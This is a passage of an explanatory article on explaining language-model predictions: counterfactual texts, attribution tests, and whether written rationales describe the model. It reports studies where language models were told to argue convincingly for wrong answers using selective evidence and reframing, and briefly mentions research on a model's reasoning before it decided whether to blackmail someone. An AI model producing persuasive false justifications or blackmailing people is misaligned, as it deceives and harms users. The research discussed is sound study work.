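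The method also takes a lot of computation, since every masked version of a prompt needs its own set of runs. And it can't explain behaviour that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model's articles lean to the right for every headline, masking words won't bring the score below the threshold. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result is still informative, because it suggests that the system causes the lean, rather than the wording.

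## Can generated or retrieved examples show what caused a prediction?

Generated or retrieved examples can show what caused a prediction, but one example is not enough. A successful counterfactual shows only that an edit was sufficient to change the target model's output. To estimate how much a single concept matters, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, researchers average the change in output over many pairs of texts, which must differ only in that concept. A language model can write the second text of each pair, or a retrieval model can look for one among existing texts. On a 2023 test with restaurant reviews, generated texts gave much better estimates than retrieved ones. On a 2026 benchmark with longer texts and stricter counterfactuals, retrieved texts did better.

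### What one flip leaves open

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a restaurant review comes with a good rating. It gives the review "The lobster was wonderful, but the waiter ignored us" a 0.62 probability of a good rating. A language model, told to make the remark about the food negative, writes "The lobster was a disgrace, and the waiter ignored us". The probability falls to 0.12 and the prediction flips.

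Besides changing the verdict on the food, the edit changed the tone from mild to angry and replaced "but" with "and", which removed the contrast with the service. A calmer version, "The lobster was bland, and the waiter ignored us", might score 0.30. Both versions criticise the food, so the difference of 0.18 between their scores must come from how they criticise it.

The flip also depended on the review's original score, which was already close to the cut-off of 0.5. If the same edit lowered a glowing review's score from 0.97 to 0.85, the predicted label would stay the same, even though the food had affected that score too.

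Rewording alone can change many predictions. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model was biased.

Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models, only 5 of 120 tests were still significant. With the same stricter test, they did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

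### The effect of a concept

The causal effect of a concept on one prediction is the difference in the target model's output when that concept changes and everything independent of it stays the same. If $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}$ the version with the new value, the effect is

$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

The average over all texts is the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

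The *do* means that someone sets concept *C* to a value in every text, whatever value it had before. With four invented reviews, the calculation for food might look like this:

| Review | Food praised | Food criticised | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| Glowing | 0.97 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| Lukewarm | 0.55 | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Hostile | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.22 |

The average effect is −0.25. Only two of the four predictions flip, so the flip rate would miss the changes in the other two. The hostile review originally criticised the food, so its rewritten version is the one that praises it.

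Restaurants with bad food often have bad service as well, so comparing the average output for reviews that praise the food with the average for those that criticise it would mix the effects of food and service. This comparison would be easier because it requires no rewriting, but service is a confounder, since whatever makes a restaurant bad affects both the food and the rest of the review.

### Writing the other text or finding it

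*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways to obtain the second text. In the first, a language model rewrites the original, using a prompt that specifies the concept to change and the confounders to keep fixed.

Deciding which concepts a rewrite should hold fixed requires a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. In an example from Gat and colleagues, a patient describes a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the cough may have caused the sore throat. To measure the cough's direct effect on a predicted diagnosis, the rewrite should keep the sore throat unchanged. Measuring the total effect requires letting the sore throat improve along with the cough. When Gat and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to allow this, one of its two rewrites made the throat better and the other left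 it much as it was.

The second way is matching, in which the program searches a collection for a text that already has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. It measures resemblance with an encoder, a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. A general-purpose encoder might lead the program to pick another review about lobster, even if that review described excellent service, so the researchers train an encoder to prioritize the concepts that must stay fixed.

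For each training text, they assemble four sets. If the original is the lobster review and the food should become bad, the sets might contain these texts:

| Set | Example | Food | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | The lobster was bland, and the waiter ignored us | Bad | Bad |
| Matches | Soggy pizza and slow service | Bad | Bad |
| Wrong counterfactuals | The lobster was wonderful, and the waiter looked after us | Good | Good |
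| Non-matches | Dull curry, but friendly staff | Bad | Good |

ChatGPT writes the counterfactuals, including the wrong ones, which change a different concept. The others are real reviews, which smaller models sort by predicting their concepts. Training then moves the original closer to texts from one set, $X_+$, than to texts from another, $X_-$, by minimising

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x,\,x_-)/\tau}}$$

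where *s* is the similarity between two encoded texts and τ controls how sharply the formula separates close texts from distant ones. The researchers add up six such terms, one for each pair of sets, so that the encoder learns to rank the sets in the order of the table. Wrong counterfactuals rank above non-matches because they may at least share the original's style.

Once the encoder is trained, matching doesn't require a large language model. The encoder never uses the target model, so one encoder can help explain any number of classifiers.

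### Getting the order right

Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum standard, order-faithfulness. An explanation method *S* meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}(C_1) > \text{CaCE}(C_2)$$

The scores can be on any scale. An auditor of a hiring model, for example, may only need to know whether gender affects its predictions more than experience does.

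They prove that what they call non-causal methods, which use only the texts, outputs and concept labels already in a dataset, can fail this standard. Suppose the reviews that complain about service are exactly the ones written in capital letters. One classifier lowers the score by 0.3 for bad service. A second ignores service and lowers the score by 0.3 for capital letters. Both lower it by 0.2 for bad food. Their outputs are identical for every review in the dataset, so a non-causal method has to give both the same explanation. If it ranks service above food, it is right about the first classifier and wrong about the second. Rewriting one service complaint in lower case and running both classifiers on it would reveal the difference.

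They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but this result depends heavily on its definition. An approximate counterfactual has to satisfy

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x_{\text{true}}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

so its errors must average out to zero. A language model that gets angrier whenever it criticises food makes the same kind of error every time, and the average keeps it. Matching has a similar weakness. If every complaint in the collection is in capital letters, no retrieved complaint can separate the two causes. The proof therefore describes what good counterfactuals would achieve, and only experiments can show whether the available ones are good enough.

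### Restaurant reviews with human edits

The main experiment used CEBaB, a benchmark of OpenTable reviews that people had edited to change one concept at a time. Each of the four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) can be positive, negative or unknown, so there are six possible changes per concept, or 24 in total. The five target models predicted star ratings. Three were small models trained on the reviews, and the other two were Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

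For each change, Gat and colleagues compared the effect estimated from a generated or retrieved text with the effect measured from the human edit. Each effect is a list of five differences, one for each star rating. The table shows the average error over all changes and target models, combining three distance measures.

| Source of the second text | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
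| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general-purpose encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random text with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generation had just over half the error of the best matching method. T5, a much smaller model than ChatGPT, did best, but it required training on human edits.

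Averaging helped every method because it reduces random error. Averaging ten random choices was almost as accurate as using the trained encoder's single best match. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) also reduces random error, by pooling the estimates for similar concepts. This assumes that the concepts' effects are similar in size, though not necessarily in direction.

Most of the trained encoder's error came from the collection of texts it could choose from. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to that collection, the encoder's error with one chosen text fell from 0.52 to 0.09. It could select a close counterfactual when one was available, but ordinary reviews seldom include one.

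Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generation. Explaining 100 reviews with ten texts each took the encoder 0.27 seconds and ChatGPT 295 seconds. For one review and one text, the times were 0.03 and 2.45 seconds, a factor of about 80. ChatGPT's time for 100 reviews is about 100 times its time for one, so the larger factor applies only if users send requests one at a time. It also excludes the time needed to train an encoder for each concept.

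### Known counterfactuals reverse the result

Human edits are an imperfect reference, because an editor who changes one concept has to guess what else would have been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guess by generating the data. Its three datasets cover violence against nurses, diseases described in forum posts, and job applicants' personal statements. Equations determine the value of each concept from the concepts that influence it and random noise. GPT-4o then turns the values into a text of just over 300 words, following a template and a brief description of the writer.

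To produce a counterfactual, a program changes one concept, keeps the noise, template and sketch, and recalculates every concept that depends on the change. GPT-4o then writes the new text, with its own randomness switched off. In the nursing data, for example, this equation sets the department:

$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

*G* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, *R* is a number for race, and ε is the noise. If a male nurse has *R* = 0 and ε = 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Changing the nurse's gender to female lowers the sum to 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. The counterfactual therefore changes both gender and department, so the effect of gender on the prediction includes the effect of changing department.

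Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five target models. In the table, order-faithfulness is the share of pairs of changes that a method ranks in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Source of the second text | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general-purpose encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
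| Matching with an encoder trained on the target's task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Generation predicted the order no better than chance. Toker and colleagues argue that generation had done well on CEBaB because people and language models both edit as little as possible, so a model could score well by imitating human edits. The texts in their own test are longer, and the right answer depends on equations that Gemini was not given.

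That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the generated counterfactuals false. If Gemini changes only the gender and the target model's output changes, the target model is responding to that edit. This comparison tests whether the mention of gender matters when the rest of the text stays the same, while the benchmark measures the total effect of being a man or a woman in its artificial world. An auditor might reasonably want to know either.

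The missing downstream changes are probably not the whole explanation. In a smaller test on personal statements, Toker and colleagues compared four prompts. They say the best one tells Gemini which concepts may change as a result of the edit, and they used it in the main experiment. But its order-faithfulness was 0.54, compared with 0.58 for a simpler prompt that keeps all other concepts fixed. Telling Gemini about the causal graph did not help it predict the consequences of a change, even though the benchmark rewards correct predictions.

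The winning matching method also had an advantage because its encoder was a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the target models, and one of the targets was itself a DeBERTa model trained for that task. The error was only 0.16 for this target but 0.48 for GPT-4o, not far below the 0.52 to 0.53 of several other matching methods. On CEBaB, a similar encoder trained to predict star ratings had done no better than random choice when retrieving one text. Toker and colleagues did not test the encoder that Gat's team designed, so the best kind of matching is still unknown.

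### Edits that change something else

When language models rewrite a text, they often make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when it rewrote a text for another purpose. They wanted to measure how individual features of a text affect its score from a reward model, which scores the responses of other language models during training.

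In one study, researchers tested their method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6 because the rewrite also removed the errors. Someone who simply compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

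Reber and colleagues fix this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original value. If *y* is a review that starts with a vowel and *R* is the reward model's score, the estimate is

$$R(\text{rewrite back to a vowel}) - R(\text{rewrite to a consonant})$$

The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, as it should be. Both texts in the comparison had passed through GPT-4o, and neither had typing errors. Across the dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite got worse as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

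The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score adds to that of the feature. Corrected spelling meets the first condition, but the angry tone in the lobster example does not, because a language model may use an angry tone to criticise food and a warm one to praise it. Rewriting twice would leave that difference in the estimate.

Another option is to discard bad edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) had two language models compare each original with its edited version, without telling them which was which or what should have changed. It kept an edit only if both models found that the intended attribute had changed, the attribute under study had not, and the text was still fluent. It also used placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms.

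Some concepts are hard to separate even with careful editing. The language model's prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a warning about phrases such as "a gay man", which gives both sexual orientation and gender, so deleting the whole phrase would remove both.

### Using counterfactuals to test attributions

Counterfactuals can also test whether an attribution method identifies the words that affect a prediction. The usual test deletes the words the method picks out, but the broken text this leaves may itself change the prediction.

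Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace words instead of deleting them. They mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with words that suit a different label, and the target model classifies the result. If the prediction doesn't flip, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. With a better attribution method, the editor should need to replace fewer words to flip the prediction.

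They also checked how unusual the altered texts were for the target model, Google's Gemma 2B. They counted a text as abnormal if its likelihood under Gemma was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. For the general-purpose version of Gemma, 1% to 11% of the editors' texts on film sentiment were abnormal, depending on the editor and the attribution method. Deleting the words made 20% to 81% of the texts abnormal, and replacing them with a placeholder made at least 93% abnormal.

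This affected the test results. With the general-purpose Gemma, different editors gave similar rankings of the attribution methods, while deletion and placeholders gave inconsistent ones. A version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task classed almost none of the altered texts as abnormal, even those full of placeholders. This doesn't show that the texts were normal, because fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual wording, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out.

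Unnatural text can also hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) replaced sentences in a language model's written reasoning before the model decided whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models changed the decision little, because the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point changed its plans more often. A researcher who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

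The next table shows the average share of words that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had to mask with the fine-tuned Gemma. Lower shares are better, and each range covers three editors. Gradient norm is a gradient method for text, and erasure removes one word at a time.

| Attribution method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 32–35% | 29–32% | 43–45% |
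| Erasure | 33–37% | 33–34% | 42–43% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44–46% | 43–44% | 44–47% |
| SHAP | 44–46% | 43–44% | 44–47% |
| Random words | 44–46% | 43–44% | 44–46% |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than random words on any dataset. On news topics, even the best methods beat random words only slightly, and with the general-purpose Gemma none did so consistently. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because the researchers averaged only five gradients per text. The 50% limit also shrinks the differences between methods, because a text whose prediction never flips counts as 50%.

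An attribution method scores well on this test by finding words that are useful to replace, but as the chipmaker headline showed, these may differ from the words that supported the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor can also flip a prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the target model. An attribution method could then score well without identifying the shortcut.

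## When can a written rationale be trusted to describe the model?

A written rationale can be trusted to describe the target model only if its claims were based on evidence of how that model behaves or were later tested against that behaviour. A language model that is given only one input and one output has no such evidence, yet it can write a convincing reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Attribution scores, criticism and retrieved documents usually improve the text, but it is harder to show that they make it more accurate about the target model. When a language model judged the narratives from *NEURON*, a clinical system that uses retrieved documents, it gave them 0.82 for usefulness, compared with 0.50 for plain SHAP output, but the faithfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.75.

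### Reasons for an answer, right or wrong

A language model that sees only the loan application and the decision to refuse it will probably cite the applicant's debts as the reason, whatever the bank's model relied on. If the bank's model had approved the loan, the language model could have cited the applicant's regular income and only one missed payment.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tested how far this flexibility goes by asking the explainer to justify wrong answers. They took 500 multiple-choice commonsense questions and picked a "second-best" answer for each. For example, the explainer had to defend "trouble", not "control", as the thing governments sometimes have too much of. They also took 600 sentence pairs in which the second sentence either followed from or contradicted the first, and had the explainer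 argue that the relationship was neutral.

The prompts told the explainer to convince the audience that the wrong answer was definitely correct. The results therefore show how persuasive such an explanation can be, and not how often an ordinary request produces a misleading one. Crowd workers rated how convincing each second-best answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after they read the explanation:

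| Explainer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large, and even that one needs caution because the "before" ratings differ by up to 0.78, more than GPT-4's gain of 0.57. Those ratings should have been about equal, since nobody had read an explanation yet. The raters evidently used the scale differently, and those who gave the lowest initial ratings had the most room to raise them.

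Three language models also rated the answers. For the commonsense questions, Vicuna's average rating rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral's barely changed. These figures are the same to two decimal places for every explainer. Unless that is a reporting error, the models may have been responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. None of the models' ratings correlated significantly with people's.

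Ajwani and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo check the explanations for ten persuasion strategies. Between 79% and 90% of the commonsense explanations compared the wrong answer favourably with the alternatives, and between 67% and 79% used evidence selectively. At least 92% of the explanations for the sentence pairs reframed the question. In one pair, the first sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first. GPT-4's justification for "neutral" was that the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. This described the sentences accurately but changed the meaning of "neutral" to "an incomplete summary".

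Ajwani and colleagues did not count these strategies in explanations of correct answers, where they expect to find them too, so readers can't treat them as warning signs. The instruction to sound certain may also explain some of the confident tone.

The last experiment by Ajwani and colleagues tested whether the explainers reached wrong answers by logical steps. They represented a question as a tree, with the question at the root, reasoning steps along each branch, and an answer at the end. A language model received the tree as text, with the path to one answer, and had to give the path to another. When random characters replaced the orderly names of the steps, the scores of every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fell to zero. GPT-4 failed on nearly half of the trees with six branches of six steps. Ajwani and colleagues infer that misleading explanations depend more on wording than on deduction.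 This inference is loose because failing to trace a path through symbols doesn't show how a model writes about governments, and the models tested date from early 2024.

In May 2026, a different team used harder questions and tested explanations of both right and wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Some participants also read an argument for the answer by a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and others read its arguments for and against. Another group saw R1's own written reasoning, and one more saw a summary of it.

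| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

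The last column matters most for rationales. DeepSeek-V3 had no part in producing the answers and wrote its arguments afterwards. Yet participants found those arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, well ahead of the text R1 wrote while producing it. R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, but the ratings clearly don't indicate whether an explanation came from the process that produced the answer.

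The effect on people's judgement is less certain. With 25 people per condition, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54% and 58% could easily be chance, and the one between 58% and 47% might be too. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But participants who saw only the answer did worst by that measure. Of the answers they accepted, 47% were wrong, compared with 44% for those who read an argument in the answer's favour, because the argument raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

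Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite two other studies from 2026 in which people often found a language model's explanations of wrong predictions persuasive. They add that an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful, since it can accurately describe bad reasoning. They propose treating rationales as arguments for a person to weigh. In medicine, a language model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. A rationale written from the input alone is acceptable for this use, because it isn't meant to describe another model's reasoning.

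### Telling the explainer which words mattered

If the rationale is meant to describe the target model, the prompt can include evidence about that model, such as SHAP scores or the words an attribution method ranks highest. Anyone can then compare the rationale with the scores, as the checks on narratives do. The explainer still has to guess why a feature mattered. A list of important words also leaves out how the words interact. In an example from Sun, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence, and the name "Rodney" appears in both. A high score for "Rodney" doesn't show that the model relied on the match between the two sentences. Some attribution methods therefore score pairs of words.

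Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use important words as feedback on a finished draft. The target model is a language model that answers a question, explains its answer, and then rewrites the explanation in response to feedback for up to three rounds. In one version, the feedback is the model's own written criticism of the draft. In the others, it is a list of five important words. The model can choose the words itself, or software can choose them using the model's attention weights or Integrated Gradients.

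To test the explanations, Wang and Atanasova had GPT-4o insert a random adjective or adverb into the input. Suppose the target model has to decide whether "The woman is outdoors" follows from "A woman reads on a bench", and answers that it can't tell. After the insertion, the sentence is "A woman reads on a wet bench", and the model now answers that it does follow. The word "wet" must have made the difference, so an explanation of the new answer should mention it. The unfaithfulness rate is

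$$\frac{\text{explanations that omit the inserted word}}{\text{insertions that changed the prediction}}$$

They ran this on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 20 insertions per example and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the average rates after three rounds:

| Feedback | Unfaithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 54.8% |
| None (most typical of 20 drafts) | 49.7% |
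| The model's written criticism | 47.6% |
| Five words chosen by the model | 37.2% |
| Five words chosen by Integrated Gradients | 36.3% |
| Five words chosen by attention | 36.0% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Lists of words clearly worked better than written criticism, although written criticism produced the longest explanations. Longer explanations do better on this test because they are more likely to include the inserted word, but length can't account for the whole difference.

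The test only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so an explanation can easily pass for the wrong reason. "She is reading on a wet bench, and benches are usually in parks" would pass, although the wetness plays no part in the reasoning. An explanation that repeated the entire input would always pass. A list of five words also pushes the model to mention five words from a short input. If the input has 20 words, five random ones would include the inserted word a quarter of the time. Working all five into every explanation would then reduce the failure rate from 55% to about 41%, even if the list contained no information about what mattered. The main comparison doesn't include a version with random words. Random words had done as well as important ones when Wang, Wang and Feldhus used them as feedback on counterfactuals.

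For the same reason, it is too early to conclude, as Wang and Atanasova do, that these models can identify what their own predictions depend on. Words the model chose worked nearly as well as words from the attribution methods, but much of the effect in both cases might come from the extra mentions. The attribution versions also add up the absolute scores for each word, so the feedback doesn't distinguish a word that supported the answer from one that counted against it.

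Another method in Sun's thesis passes highlighted words through an additional neural network while the model generates the explanation. Its best unfaithfulness rates on the three datasets were between 33% and 87%, compared with 18% to 44% for rewriting. The comparison is rough, because Wang and Atanasova took the 33% to 87% figures from an earlier paper that may have used different insertions and examples. Rewriting has the practical advantage of needing no retraining.

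### A critic that sees only the draft

A second language model can also criticise the draft. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Refine*, pair a generator, which writes the explanation, with a critic:

1. The generator answers the question and explains its answer.
2. The critic decides whether the explanation needs improvement.
3. The critic writes feedback and then its own suggested explanation.
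4. The generator reads both and writes a new version.

In their example, the question is where to borrow coffee. The generator chooses a convenience store and explains why. The critic's feedback is that the generator has misinterpreted "borrow", and the generator then corrects both its explanation and its answer. The correction gives the user a better answer, but the new explanation is for that answer and doesn't show why the generator first chose the convenience store.

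The critic has no record of how the generator responds to other inputs, so it can only judge whether the explanation makes sense. The evaluation by Wang and colleagues has the same limit, because its three automatic measures scored how well the text matched a human-written explanation or how many errors it contained. They tested the method on commonsense questions, sentence pairs and medical claims, and compared it with Self-Refine, in which one model gives itself feedback. The generators and critics were Qwen2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B.

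On commonsense questions, Cross-Refine usually scored better than Self-Refine. On TIGERScore, which subtracts points for each error, Llama 3 scored −5.64 with Self-Refine, −2.16 with another copy of Llama 3 as critic, and −1.71 with Qwen2 as critic. On medical claims, however, when Qwen2 or Llama 3 was the generator and the critic came from another model family, the explanations scored worse than with Self-Refine on all three measures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of medical knowledge, which leads critics to give bad advice. When Mixtral was the generator, though, both of the other models helped as critics.

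The rewritten explanations were usually closer in meaning to the critic's suggestion than to the generator's first draft. When Qwen2 criticised Mixtral's explanations of sentence pairs, for example, the rewrites had a similarity of 0.84 to Qwen2's suggestions and 0.37 to Mixtral's drafts. The final text therefore mostly gave Qwen2's reason for Mixtral's answer.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate "perceived faithfulness" by checking for made-up or false information. But an explanation can be accurate about its subject and still misdescribe the model. The study was small, with ten questions from each of two datasets and two raters per explanation. In several cases, raters scored the medical explanations higher than the commonsense ones. The researchers think this may be because people without medical training couldn't spot the mistakes.

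A critic can find errors about the target model in a draft explanation only if there is something to compare the draft with. When Kim and colleagues tried reflection without rerunning their game-playing models, the explanations predicted the models' moves hardly any better than before.

### Retrieved documents and the NEURON system

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents from a collection, chosen to suit the question, so that it doesn't have to rely on what it remembers from training. *NEURON* applies this to predictions of whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It works in five steps:

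1. A target model makes the prediction from 18 features, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, mostly measured in the first day of intensive care. It also receives information from the patient's codes in SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that arranges medical concepts in a hierarchy. This takes the form of category counts and an embedding of 32 numbers.
2. SHAP scores each feature. A program ranks the features by the size of their scores and reads the direction from the sign. It merges the 32 numbers into one item, because none of them has a medical meaning by itself.
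3. The system retrieves the medical concepts and clinical notes for this hospital stay. It adds entries from a knowledge base that the researchers compiled from medical literature, with a typical threshold for each feature. For oxygen saturation, the threshold is 91% or less.
4. Ordinary code writes the passages that list the main features with their values and directions, which leaves less for the language model to invent.
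5. A language model, Qwen2.5 14B, receives all of this under separate headings. It writes a section on each kind of evidence and a final paragraph that relates everything to the patient's risk.

The researchers compared the narratives with SHAP scores written out as text. A different language model, gpt-oss 20B, judged both from 0 to 1 on four criteria, and the researchers averaged 30 runs:

| Criterion | SHAP as text | NEURON narrative |
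|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The gain in the average comes almost entirely from plausibility, usefulness and sensemaking. Sensemaking contributed most, and an explanation rates higher on it for organising the features into an interpretive narrative, which a list of scores can't do. No clinicians rated the explanations, although the researchers plan a study with clinicians. All 30 runs used the same patient's data, so the average is little evidence of how the system would do on other patients.

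The narratives' 94% coverage of the SHAP scores excludes the SNOMED embedding, so they could omit a large contribution from it without lowering the figure. They averaged 72% on a stricter measure that requires a feature's name, value and direction all to be correct. Even with retrieval, the smaller language model, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the prompt showed that neither drug had been given. The larger model was more reliable, but its text still contained outside information.

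The sample narrative attributes the patient's low oxygen to a probable build-up of fluid in the lungs and describes the case as complicated by acute respiratory failure. The fluid build-up is a medical interpretation. The respiratory failure might come from the SNOMED codes, which the target model received, or from the clinical notes, which it did not. Because the prompt forbids mentioning SHAP or attribution, a doctor reading the final paragraph can't tell which statements describe the target model and which describe the patient.

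Medical facts can make even a mistaken prediction look reasonable. Of the patients whom the best version of the target model classified as likely to die, 44% survived. The knowledge base would still provide sound medical reasons for many of those errors.

Whether retrieval provides evidence about the target model depends on what the documents contain. For the loan applicant, a system might retrieve any of these:

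| Retrieved document | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A lending guide that calls debts above 40% of income risky | High debt is a good reason to refuse |
| Records of similar applicants, with who later defaulted | Applicants like this one often default |
| Records of similar applicants, with the scores this model gave them | The model responds to debt |

The lending guide and the records of defaults would be the same for any bank's model, so only the model's own scores can show whether it relies on debt. If the bank's model gave a score of 0.38 to an applicant with debts at 35% of income and otherwise similar details, that would be weak evidence that debt affects its scores, because real applicants usually differ in several ways at once. Matched examples are meant to control for those other differences. NEURON retrieves no predictions for other patients, so its evidence about the target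 model comes from the SHAP scores and the prediction itself.

### Testing the explainer where the answers are known

Most explanations are hard to check because nobody knows the right answers. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses small artificial worlds in which software can compute the right answers. The explanations are of policies, which are models that choose an action in each situation, such as a program that moves a character across a frozen lake. An explanation of a move might claim that it was the safest one available or that another would have led to a dead end. The paper tests whether language models can get these facts right.

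Each world has a finite number of states *s* and actions *a*, and a table of probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ that action *a* leads from state *s* to state $s'$. A program called a probabilistic model checker works through every reachable state. For each action, it calculates the chance of eventually reaching the goal if all later moves are the best possible:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

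Here $V(s)$ is the best chance of success from state *s*, which is 1 at the goal and 0 where the goal is out of reach. Suppose moving right on the ice reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and falls into a hole with probability 0.2, so its value is 0.80. Moving down leads with probability 0.8 to a square where the best chance is 0.9, and otherwise to one where it is 0.7, so its value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. Moving down is therefore better, although moving right looks more direct. If a language model explains a move to the right as the best option, the test can prove that explanation wrong.

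The system generates ten types of question from these values. Some ask for the best action, the worst action, a full ranking or the probability of success. Others ask which of two states is safer, whether a group of states contains a dead end, or whether every successful route passes through a given state.

The system also tries to choose difficult cases. For comparisons between two states, it prefers those with similar values:

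$$\delta = 1 - |V(s_1) - V(s_2)|$$

For the best action, the selection method prioritizes states where few of the available actions are optimal, which are supposed to be harder. This had little effect. In 220 comparisons with randomly chosen cases, the selected cases lowered the score in 75, raised it in 61 and left it unchanged in 84.

Gross and Spieker tested three language models in seven worlds, with up to 20 cases per type of question. The language models received a description of the world and the state, and gave short answers in a fixed format.

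| World | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Water jugs | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Parcel delivery | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Stock trading | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
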